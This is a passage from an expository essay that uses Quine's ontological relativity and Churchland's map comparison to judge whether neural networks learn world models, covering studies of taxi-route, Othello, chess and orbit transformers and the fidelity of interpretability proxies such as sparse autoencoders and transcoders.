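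Wallace also imagines how aliens with a theory of gravity, T, that is better than ours could judge this. For them, an interpreted theory is a pair (X, ρ), where X is a mathematical structure and ρ is a rule that maps X to T. The right ρ is the one that makes the best sense of what human physicists do. Here T is the canonical system and ρ is the translation map.

This account explains how one representation can be judged by another, but not what connects T to the world. Wallace thinks that nobody can explain that without using some representation. This is a minor problem in the deer example, since ecologists could recognize and count deer long before they had equations for them. It is more serious in fundamental physics, where there may be no independent description to use instead.

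### Swapping every object for another

Quine argued that a theory always has many translation maps that fit the evidence equally well. His argument uses a *proxy function*, a rule f that replaces every object with another, so that no two objects get the same replacement. Each predicate P gets a new reading P′ to match:

P′(f(x)) if and only if P(x)

Suppose a herd consists of Ann, Bea and Cal. Ann is Cal's mother, and Cal is the only fawn. Let f replace Ann with Bea, Bea with Cal, and Cal with Ann. The name "Ann" now refers to Bea, "Bea" to Cal, and "Cal" to Ann. The word "fawn" now applies only to Ann, and "is the mother of" now relates Bea to Ann and no other pair. On the new reading, "Ann is the mother of Cal" is about Bea and Ann, and it is still true. "Bea is a fawn" is still false. Every other sentence in these words keeps its truth value, including general ones such as "there is exactly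 one fawn".

Quine's own example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, replaces each physical object with its complement, which is all of space and time outside it. "Deer" would then apply to the whole universe except any one deer. People would still agree to "there's a deer" on the same occasions as before. Asking them which they mean wouldn't help, because their answer could be reinterpreted in the same way.

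A proxy function loses no information, like the typesetter's swap of "wet" and "dry". A reader could discover that swap by looking out of the window, but no observation can reveal a proxy function, because it changes the reference of every word together. Quine concluded that one can state what a theory is about only relative to a background theory or language whose words one takes for granted. He called this *ontological relativity*. He claimed that the evidence supports a structure of connected sentences but doesn't determine which objects fill the places in it. He didn't suggest that biologists should stop believing in deer, and he thought it would be pointless to exchange ordinary objects for their proxies.

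Quine's argument is less exact than it looks. He gave no general method for constructing the background theory, and his precise examples come from mathematics, where replacing one kind of object with another can have side effects. For instance, mathematicians can replace each whole number with the set of all smaller ones. Set theory can express all of arithmetic this way, but arithmetic can't express all of set theory. The replacement also gives numbers new properties, such as 7 being a member of 9, which makes no sense in ordinary arithmetic.

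Swapping elephants for ants causes similar trouble. A theory of elephants might include the claim that they are the largest land animals, and a theory of ants might include queens and workers. The ants can't take the elephants' place under the existing theory of ants. The swap requires a third theory, which copies the pattern of the elephant theory onto ants and gives "largest land animal" a new meaning. Swapping real elephants for real ants also seems to require objects that are already distinct before any theory describes them, because the models logicians use contain only featureless points and the relations between them.

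These objections show that Quine left much of the background theory's role unexplained. But they don't undermine the example of the three deer, because the third theory is just the old theory with its words reinterpreted, which is what Quine proposed. The extra properties of sets appear only when someone uses the vocabulary of set theory, which fits his view that questions about objects need a background language.

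Ontological relativity matters little in practice when testing the deer model, because the ecologist and her critics share a language in which "deer" refers to deer. It matters more to anyone who hopes that a good fit alone will determine what a model is about, especially if they allow any translation map.

### Comparing maps with other maps

The philosopher Paul Churchland was more optimistic about what such comparisons can achieve. His book *Plato's Camera* describes the mind as a collection of maps. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the idea using faces. One population of neurons represents the ways faces differ, with a dimension for each difference, and seeing a particular face activates one region of that space. The brain forms these maps slowly by adjusting the connections between neurons.

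A person can't compare such a map with the world directly, but can check it against other maps and repeated sensory experience. Churchland matches two maps by their internal structure. For example, someone can match two unlabeled road maps of the same region, drawn at different scales, by shrinking and turning one until the junctions line up. If the roads are irregular enough, only one alignment will work. Shuffling the towns at random would spoil the match because the distances between them would no longer agree. A follower of Quine could correctly reply that "distance" can be reinterpreted too, but if people keep its meaning fixed, most pairs of maps would still fail the test.

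A better map can also contain a worse one as an approximation. The simplest model of a growing herd of N deer is

dN/dt = rN

where r is the growth rate. On this model the herd grows without limit. Ecologists often use the *logistic* model instead:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the number of deer the forest can support. If K is 1,000, a herd of 50 grows at 95% of the rate the simpler model gives, a herd of 500 grows at half that rate, and a herd of 1,000 doesn't grow at all. So the logistic model explains why the simpler one works for small herds and fails for large ones. Einstein's theory of gravity similarly explains why Newton's is very accurate where gravity is weak but slightly wrong about the orbit of Mercury.

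Churchland uses this pattern to answer the argument that present theories are probably false because most past ones were. He says scientists have kept replacing partly correct maps with more accurate ones, so future maps will probably be better still. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the old theories were worthless, but it doesn't show how much the best current map leaves out. Maps can keep improving while all sharing the same gap, as Lorenz suspected of human perception. More careful surveys of the forest would still miss where the deer go at night if they all took place by day.

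The review questions whether Churchland's account of scientific progress needs his theory of the brain. It also points out that some knowledge doesn't fit on any one map. For example, the memory of three red tomatoes smashing on a kitchen floor connects a colour, a kind of food, a number and a place. Someone checking that memory would have to check the connections as well as the separate maps.

Comparing models becomes much harder when they are computer programs. Suppose model A predicts the number of deer in each future year n. Model B makes the same predictions, except that it also runs some unrelated program for n steps and adds one deer if that program has stopped by then. The two models agree in every year if and only if that program never stops. A general method for deciding whether two models are equivalent would therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved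 in 1936 that no method can do that.

As with Tarski's theorem, the limit rules out only a single method that works for every case. An ecologist can still simulate the next hundred years with both models and compare the results, prove that two particular models are equivalent, or grow more confident with each prediction on which they agree. Real brains and computers also have finite memories, so in principle someone could compare two of them state by state, although this could take longer than the age of the universe. Churchland's approach can work without a universal method, because people usually want to know whether two maps agree closely enough over the range they care about.

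### A complete description from the inside

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a simple universe of square cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on only if exactly three are. People have built working computers out of these cells, so a large enough grid might contain observers.

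Members of an online forum used such a universe to argue about whether there can be a "view from nowhere", a description of the world that belongs to no particular observer. One argued that there can, because a list of ones and zeros recording every cell at every step would leave nothing out, and an inhabitant could rightly believe that such a list exists without knowing most of its entries. Another objected that no inhabitant could write the list, so any complete description they talked about would only be an inference from their own experience.

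The two were defending different claims. The first is that a complete description exists, meaning that every cell is definitely on or off at every step, whether or not anyone records it. The second is that nobody inside could have or verify that description. Both are true in the Game of Life, because people outside it chose the rules and can see the whole grid. Nobody can see the real universe that way, so the first claim is much less certain there.

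The second claim follows partly from counting, as it did for Breuer's observers. A small patch of cells has fewer possible states than the whole grid, so it can't store the grid's state unless the rest follows some simple pattern. The past is even harder to recover, because even a complete record of the present may not determine it. For example, a grid with a single cell on and an empty grid both lead to an empty grid at the next step.

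Inhabitants also couldn't tell which of the two kinds of cell is "really" on. If they swapped every one and zero in the list and rewrote the rules to match, the new list would fit all the same observations, as Quine would expect. They could still test the rules by predicting what nearby cells will do. After thousands of correct predictions, they would have good reason to trust the rules, and perhaps to believe that the rules also hold in distant parts of the grid. But they wouldn't know which distant cells were on.

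## A neural network's street map judged against the real one

Researchers can study some neural networks from the outside, as people can study the Game of Life. They train a network on sequences from a small world whose rules they know, such as a street plan or a board game, then check what it has learned against those rules.

In the best-known case, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The object system is the trained network, and the canonical system is a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each running from one intersection to the next. The graph is also a model. For example, it splits an intersection in two if the legal turns depend on where a driver comes from.

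### Learning from lists of turns

The networks were *transformers*, the design behind most language models. A transformer receives a sequence of symbols and gives each possible next symbol a probability. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings, or parameters, to raise the probability of the symbol that came next. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NW NE" and an end marker, and the training data included no map.

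Vafa and colleagues produced three sets of routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. The first contained 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks. The networks followed the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which was small by 2024 standards.

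The networks did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they ranked first were legal. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. For the network trained on shortest routes, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

### What the next move can't reveal

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified form of Connect-4 to show why a high share of legal moves proves little. Two players take turns to drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column, so the state of the game is just the number of discs in each column. Now take a model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7. If a column holds up to 1,000 discs, it can have any of 1,001 heights, and the share of states with no full column is

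(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

Every move is legal in those states, so the model outputs a legal move in more than 99% of states without any information about the board.

Telling two boards apart can require looking several moves ahead. Suppose column 1 holds 998 discs on one board and 997 on another, and the other columns are empty. Any sequence of one or two moves is legal on both boards, but three more discs in column 1 will fit only on the second.

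The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, makes this idea general. Two histories s₁ and s₂ belong to the same state if, for every continuation x,

s₁ followed by x is legal if and only if s₂ followed by x is legal

According to the theorem, the smallest machine that recognizes all the legal sequences has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. Shalizi and Moore define physical states in a similar way, but use the probabilities of future observations instead of legality. For a taxi, the state is the current intersection and the destination, because the end marker is legal only on arrival. That makes about 21 million states.

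### Two tests

The theorem suggests two ways a network can go wrong. It can respond differently to routes that lead to the same state, or alike to routes that lead to different states.

The *compression* test checks for the first error. It takes two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The network generates 30 complete continuations of one route, using only turns it gives a probability of at least 1%. The pair fails if the network gives any of those turns a probability below 1% when the continuation follows the other route.

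The *distinction* test checks for the second error by comparing pairs of different states. Some continuations are legal from one state but become illegal from the other at their last step, like the third disc in column 1. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts after one route and rejects after the other. *Precision* is the share of the continuations distinguished by the network that really are legal from only one of the two states. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board has a recall of zero because it accepts every continuation after every history.

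Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that still left it enough moves to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
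| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The networks trained on shortest routes did badly on everything except driving without detours. Their training routes averaged about 40 symbols, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes would include one. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

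The network trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half the states. It scored 100% when tested only one move ahead, as the Connect-4 example would suggest.

A compression score of 0.50 may be better than it sounds, because a pair fails if even one of its 30 continuations is bad. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, about half the pairs would fail.

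Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the 1% threshold is ad hoc. The threshold is part of the translation map because it determines which turns count as allowed by the network. A network trained only on shortest routes may give a legal turn a probability below 1% because it leads away from the destination, and the test then counts that turn as forbidden. Low recall could therefore come from favoring short routes as well as from failing to learn the streets. But the random-walk network also does far better than the others on the detour test, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

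### Drawing the implied map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street plan implied by each network's routes. They chose 6,400 random pairs of intersections and had the network generate a route between each pair. Their algorithm kept every intersection in its true place and used real streets wherever it could. When a route included an impossible turn, the algorithm added a false street, choosing the one that would make the largest number of later turns legal.

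Even for the random-walk network, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a check, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes and changed random turns until the share of routes with errors matched the network's. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

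This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the algorithm assumes that any error comes from a wrong map. Suppose a network has a correct map but loses track of the taxi's position. Its next few turns may be legal from the wrong intersection, and the algorithm will then tend to draw a false street to that intersection. A single altered turn in an otherwise correct route would produce less dramatic mistakes, because the later turns still match the taxi's true position. We can't tell from the drawing whether the network's map is wrong or the network lost track of the taxi.

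### Looking inside the network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network. At each step and each layer, the network represents its situation as a list of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, the researchers averaged these lists over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average for all intersections to get a characteristic pattern. By matching the network's lists on new rides to the closest pattern, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

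A readable pattern might have no effect on what the network does. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues took a taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the pattern for its true position and added the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 200 trials, the network made the move that would have been right from the new position 93% of the time. It did so 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections, and never when they changed nothing.

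The researchers found the streets in a similar way. They added an intersection's pattern, gave the network a legal move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The pattern that grew most belonged to the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. The network also contains a kind of compass that points toward the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal moves but rarely reached distant places.

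The network stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in only 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation lies in 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger and favour illegal moves. This happens mostly on long rides with the destination still far away, which were rare in training. Training rides typically began nine moves from their destination, while the random pairs used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. In a repeat of the exercise with random pairs, the network reached 81% of destinations and made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides, so at least half of its failures were rides that made no illegal move but never arrived.

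Beckmann and colleagues also challenge the compression test, which is supposed to show whether the network recognises that two routes lead to the same place. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network's internal position was correct at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the two positions were still almost always correct. The test was apparently detecting errors that the network made later in long rides.

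Strengthening the pattern for the true position after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of rides without illegal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%. This supports the proposed explanation, but the remaining failures may have other causes.

Vafa and colleagues could reply that they defined success by the sequences a network generates, and that a map is of limited use to a driver who keeps getting lost. That is a fair defence of the detour test, but it doesn't support the claim that the network lacks a street map.

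The original verdict is much better supported for the other two networks. With the same methods, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections for the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% for the one trained with simulated traffic. The original study read the position correctly more than 90% of the time in both networks, but it used a different method and averaged over ordinary routes, which gives busy intersections more weight.

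More training and a different objective also help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. A standard network scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of routes when random turns replaced 75% of its choices. They trained another network to predict its own next internal state from its present state and the next move, and it scored 0.71 and completed 95% of routes. This objective resembles requiring a coarse description in physics to predict its own future. Beckmann and colleagues found smaller gains in networks of another size, where the same method raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.56.

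### Othello and chess

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's pieces. Different openings can lead to the same board, so both tests apply. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks that had learned only from lists of moves. The one trained on computer-generated games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. Both networks played legally on their own. But when random legal moves replaced one in ten of their choices, the network trained on computer-generated games still completed 97% of games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5%.

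Good players avoid many legal moves, so a network trained only on their games has little chance to learn the difference between a bad move and an illegal one. Random games contain both good and bad moves, just as random walks contain turns that no sensible driver would make.

Chess complicates this explanation. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 small networks on different sets of games and had them play against opponents that always moved legally. All 24 made at least one illegal move. A network given standard training on 500,000 random games eventually made an illegal move in 95% of its games against an opponent playing at random. One trained the same way on 500,000 high-quality games did so in 82%. The most effective opponent chose the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. It forced an illegal move in 97% of games even against a network trained on ten million random games.

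Researchers have also looked for the board inside such networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes earlier evidence that an Othello network first updates an internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess networks, the board they could read had no causal role in choosing the next move. A readable board is therefore only weak evidence that a network uses it, unless changing the board also changes the moves.

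### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, moved from streets to planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets at regular intervals. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton then explained them with a law of gravity, on which the force between the sun and a planet is

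F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's mechanics is the canonical system here.

To test whether the network would apply this law to a new task, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force on a planet, then had it predict the force elsewhere. The predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the predictions in each of five samples, and it found five different formulas, one of which was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

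Vafa and colleagues infer that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the samples were random selections from a single set of predictions, so if the formula changes from sample to sample, the program was probably fitting noise. The experiment is good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but not that it had five different laws.

They ran a more general test on Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network on 100 examples, and checked whether different sequences of moves leading to the same board got the same label. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for giving the same board the same label and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. One with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had apparently not helped. On a more natural question, which colour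 had more pieces, previous training raised accuracy from 75% to 96%. Random labels have the same weakness as the random payoffs in the Fitness Beats Truth theorem, because few real tasks depend on a board so arbitrarily.

### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure with planets. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that symbol 3,000 was next to symbol 3,001. It learned the order of the symbols only roughly from the data. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds in its internal representation. Without accurate distances, a network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

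Liu and colleagues then trained networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks more robust, and varied how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, the shape of the ellipse could be read from the network's internal state with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 means a perfect fit, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian.

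The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who tested it only for Newtonian forces would rate the better predictor lower. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training.

The two networks may differ less than their names suggest. In these simulations every sun has the same strength, so a planet's position and velocity determine both its ellipse and the force on it. Anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's current position could calculate the force. The networks differ in which quantity is easy to read from them, and probably in how they reach their predictions.

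### Larger models

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested several general-purpose language models, which learn from far more than lists of moves, on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but passed the compression test only 21% of the time. It often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another, even though both sets left the same arrangements possible. The 2025 study gave three newer models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it. Their predictions of the force at the remaining times were mostly poor, though they were not told that the numbers were forces.

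Current models still recall individual streets poorly. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on locations, routes and nearby places in West Lafayette, Indiana. Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 12.0%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 11.5%. With access to a map database, the models mostly scored between 92% and 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the right compass direction between two places 40% of the time without tools, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, so its answers reflected some information about the city's layout. The scores without tools mainly measure missing facts. Someone who had never visited West Lafayette would also do badly, even if they were capable of learning their way around.

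*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) comes closer to testing that ability. Its language models were trained on descriptions of how places in a simulated environment lie relative to each other, along with some shortest paths. They could then infer relations missing from the descriptions and plan routes between places that the training paths had not connected.

### No model, or a different one?

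A poor match with the canonical system doesn't show that a network lacks a coherent model, because the comparison measures only its distance from that one system. The Keplerian network is the clearest counterexample. But a poor match is also not enough to show that a network has a different model. A complete list of a network's responses fits its behaviour perfectly and explains nothing. As with Quine's reinterpretations, a good fit means little if every translation map is allowed. A rival model has to be simpler than such a list and predict what the network will do in new cases, including its mistakes.

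Vafa and colleagues tested one alternative to the full model of Othello, a coarser one in which boards count as the same if they allow the same next moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at telling boards apart when their legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. Networks they trained to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves, so the coarser model predicts some of their mistakes.

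The taxi network shows that such grouping doesn't rule out a fuller model. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, yet they could still use those patterns to tell nearly all the intersections apart. The grouping also makes some errors harmless, because when the network confuses two intersections in the same group, the move it picks is often still legal.

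The networks trained on shortest routes are the hardest to judge. They find excellent routes although their internal maps look weak, and Beckmann and colleagues found that they also have a working compass. They may combine a sense of direction with familiarity with common routes, which would explain why they do well on undisturbed routes but badly after a single detour. Researchers could test this by building a simple navigator that uses only those two things and checking whether it fails in the same places.

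## Simplified stand-ins for neural networks

A *proxy model* is a simpler model that people study in place of a neural network. An example would be a navigator built from a compass and a few common routes. When researchers test a proxy, they treat the network as the canonical system, so whatever the network does counts as correct, even its mistakes. If the network gets lost after one detour, a navigator that never got lost would be a poor proxy for it.

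Researchers build proxies because most of the numbers inside a trained network mean little on their own. They hope a simpler version will help them understand how the network works and predict what it will do with untested inputs.

### Dropping directions and merging states

One way to simplify a network is to record its internal states on many inputs, find the few directions along which those states vary most, and discard the rest. The standard tools for this are principal component analysis and the closely related singular value decomposition.

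Suppose a network reads nested brackets and records the nesting depth as two numbers. The first is 10 at odd depths and −10 at even depths, and the second is the depth itself. A researcher who tests only depths 1 and 2 sees the states (10, 1) and (−10, 2). A single line through these two points captures 100% of the variation, so a simplified network that keeps only the position along that line separates the two depths perfectly. At depth 3 the state is (10, 3), which is 2 units from the state for depth 1. Projected onto the line, the two are only 0.1 units apart, while depth 2 is about 20 units away. The simplified network will therefore probably treat depth 3 as depth 1, although the second number in the full network distinguishes them.

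Another way is to sort the recorded states into clusters and replace each state with the centre of its cluster. This coarse-graining lets people explain the network case by case, for example by noting that one cluster contains the brackets at depth 3. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, merged similar neurons instead of similar states, in networks that classify breast tumours. They worked through the layers one at a time, so that each layer could make up for errors in the one before. In a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, this reduced the mismatch in outputs by about a fifth compared with merging all the layers at once, but reduced the mismatch in internal activity, which they scored separately, by only 6%.

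### Brackets inside brackets

The main warning about such proxies comes from *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023). They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. After "( [ ]", for instance, the only closing bracket allowed is ")".

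Each network had two layers, each with one *attention head*, a mechanism that draws information from earlier positions in the sequence. The first layer appeared to work out the depth at each position, and the second used the depth to look back to the matching bracket, much like an algorithm that people had already written by hand. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention by keeping only a few directions of variation, by clustering the states, or by using *one-hot attention*, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position. They chose the directions and clusters using 1,000 training sequences, whereas one-hot attention doesn't depend on any data.

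They then compared the networks with their proxies on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, on new patterns, and on brackets nested more deeply than any in the training data. The original networks predicted closing brackets perfectly on familiar patterns, almost perfectly on new ones, and about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the proxy matched the network's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns it matched them much less often, although the network still got almost everything right. Anyone relying on the proxy would have expected failures that didn't happen. Clustering produced a similar gap. The simplified attention tended to select a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number, which suggests that the proxies preserved whether a depth was odd or even but represented the depth itself less precisely,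 as in the example with two numbers.

One-hot attention matched the network well on familiar and new patterns, but on deeper nesting it erred in the opposite direction, predicting slightly more brackets correctly than the network did. At those depths, the network often gives the most attention to the right bracket but too much to others, and the simplification removes the attention to the others.

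Both results are failures of fidelity, because the proxy is meant to predict the network, not the brackets. If a network gets 75% of brackets right and its proxy gets 80% right, they disagree on at least 5% of brackets and possibly as many as 45%. Overestimating a network may do more harm than underestimating it. Someone who found a clean bracket-matching algorithm in the one-hot proxy might trust the network with deeply nested brackets, even though the network only approximates that algorithm.

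The 1,000 training sequences used to build the proxies contained no deep nesting, which may explain some of the gaps. Friedman and colleagues agree that a wider sample might help in some cases. But they point out that a feature can matter a great deal for new inputs and still account for little of the variation between states, so a method that keeps the largest variation will drop it. The one-hot proxy also diverged from the network, even though it was not fitted to any data.

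The bracket networks were tiny, so Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer networks that predict the next character of Java programs. They simplified one attention head at a time, and the simplified versions matched the original networks more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the program than for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head that seems to copy earlier words cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. These networks were still small by current standards, and simplifying many parts at once might widen the gaps.

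### Rewriting activity as sparse features

A third kind of simplification keeps all the directions but rewrites the activity in a vocabulary that people may find easier to read. Many researchers think that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, as the taxi network did with its intersections, by letting the features' directions overlap. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover those features. It turns a state x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the state from the list:

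f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that sets most strengths to zero. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty that grows with the active features)

This resembles the trade-off between accuracy and complexity in colour naming, with λ as the weight on complexity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders that represent the 2,304 numbers in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model using 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time. Researchers then label the features by looking at the text that activates them.

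A *transcoder* imitates part of a network by taking that part's input and predicting its output, whereas an autoencoder copies a state. Substituting transcoders for the original parts throughout a network produces a *replacement model* that can run on its own. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes replacement models built at the AI company Anthropic for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial product. Transcoders replaced the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, but the attention heads were kept. The transcoders were *cross-layer*, meaning that each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. The largest version for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), and the largest for Haiku had 30 million,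 with 235 active. The average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

### What the scores miss

Whether an error of 11.5% is small depends partly on how researchers calculate it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports two common measures for its replacement layers:

error ratio = average of ‖x̂ − x‖ ÷ average of ‖x‖

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x̂ − x‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

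where x̄ is the average state. Suppose a state is a single number, which is 9 half the time and 11 the other half, and a proxy always gives 10. The error ratio is only 10%, but the explained variance is zero, because the proxy has no information about which state occurred. In the chess network, every replacement layer had an error ratio below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6.

Neither measure shows whether the network uses the part that went missing. Researchers test this by running the network with the replacement in place and measuring how much worse it predicts real text. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a different kind of decomposition. They split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters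 into about 10,000 simple parts, of which the model needs around 205 for any one token. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 with all the parts switched on, and to 2.94 with only the parts marked as important for each token.

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is only about 8%, but Bushnaq and colleagues calculated that the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. When an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the equivalent figure was 10%. Late in training, it takes a lot of computing power to reduce loss slightly, so a small gap in loss can represent most of what a model learned. The choice of training goal also affects which method looks best. The weight-based method beat transcoders when each used its usual goal, but had no clear lead when both used the same one.

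Added loss can also miss disagreements between the proxy and the network, because it compares the proxy with the text and not with the network. Suppose the network gives the right next word a probability of 0.9 in one sentence and 0.1 in another, and the proxy does the reverse. Their average loss is the same, even though they disagree about both sentences. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities would reveal the disagreement.

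A more direct score is how often the proxy and the network choose the same next token. The figure was about 50% for Anthropic's small model, while *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. An agreement rate means little without a description of the prompts, and these two aren't directly comparable because their prompts differed. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and left out the easy cases, where the model was right with a confidence of 80% or more. The newer study used a narrow set of prompts from the task it was investigating.

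High agreement can also come mostly from cases where the network is right. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested *circuits*, which are proxies that keep some of a network's components and disable the others. On one language task, a circuit agreed with the network 98.7% of the time when the network was right and 9.3% of the time when it was wrong. If the network were right 95% of the time, overall agreement would be 94%, even though the circuit reproduces few of the network's mistakes. Choosing the circuit using equal numbers of right and wrong answers raised agreement on the errors to 44.2% but lowered it on correct answers to 91.4%. Anyone who wants a proxy to predict a network's failures therefore needs the two figures separately.

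A proxy that agrees perfectly with a network may still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function, and so might fail on other inputs. For each prompt they study, they also build a local version of the proxy, with corrections added so that its outputs match the network's exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence of fidelity, so they changed features in both systems and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer.

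Their cross-layer design also involves a choice between readability and fidelity. On a prompt asking which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer, which is easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. If the network does this, the cross-layer version leaves it out.

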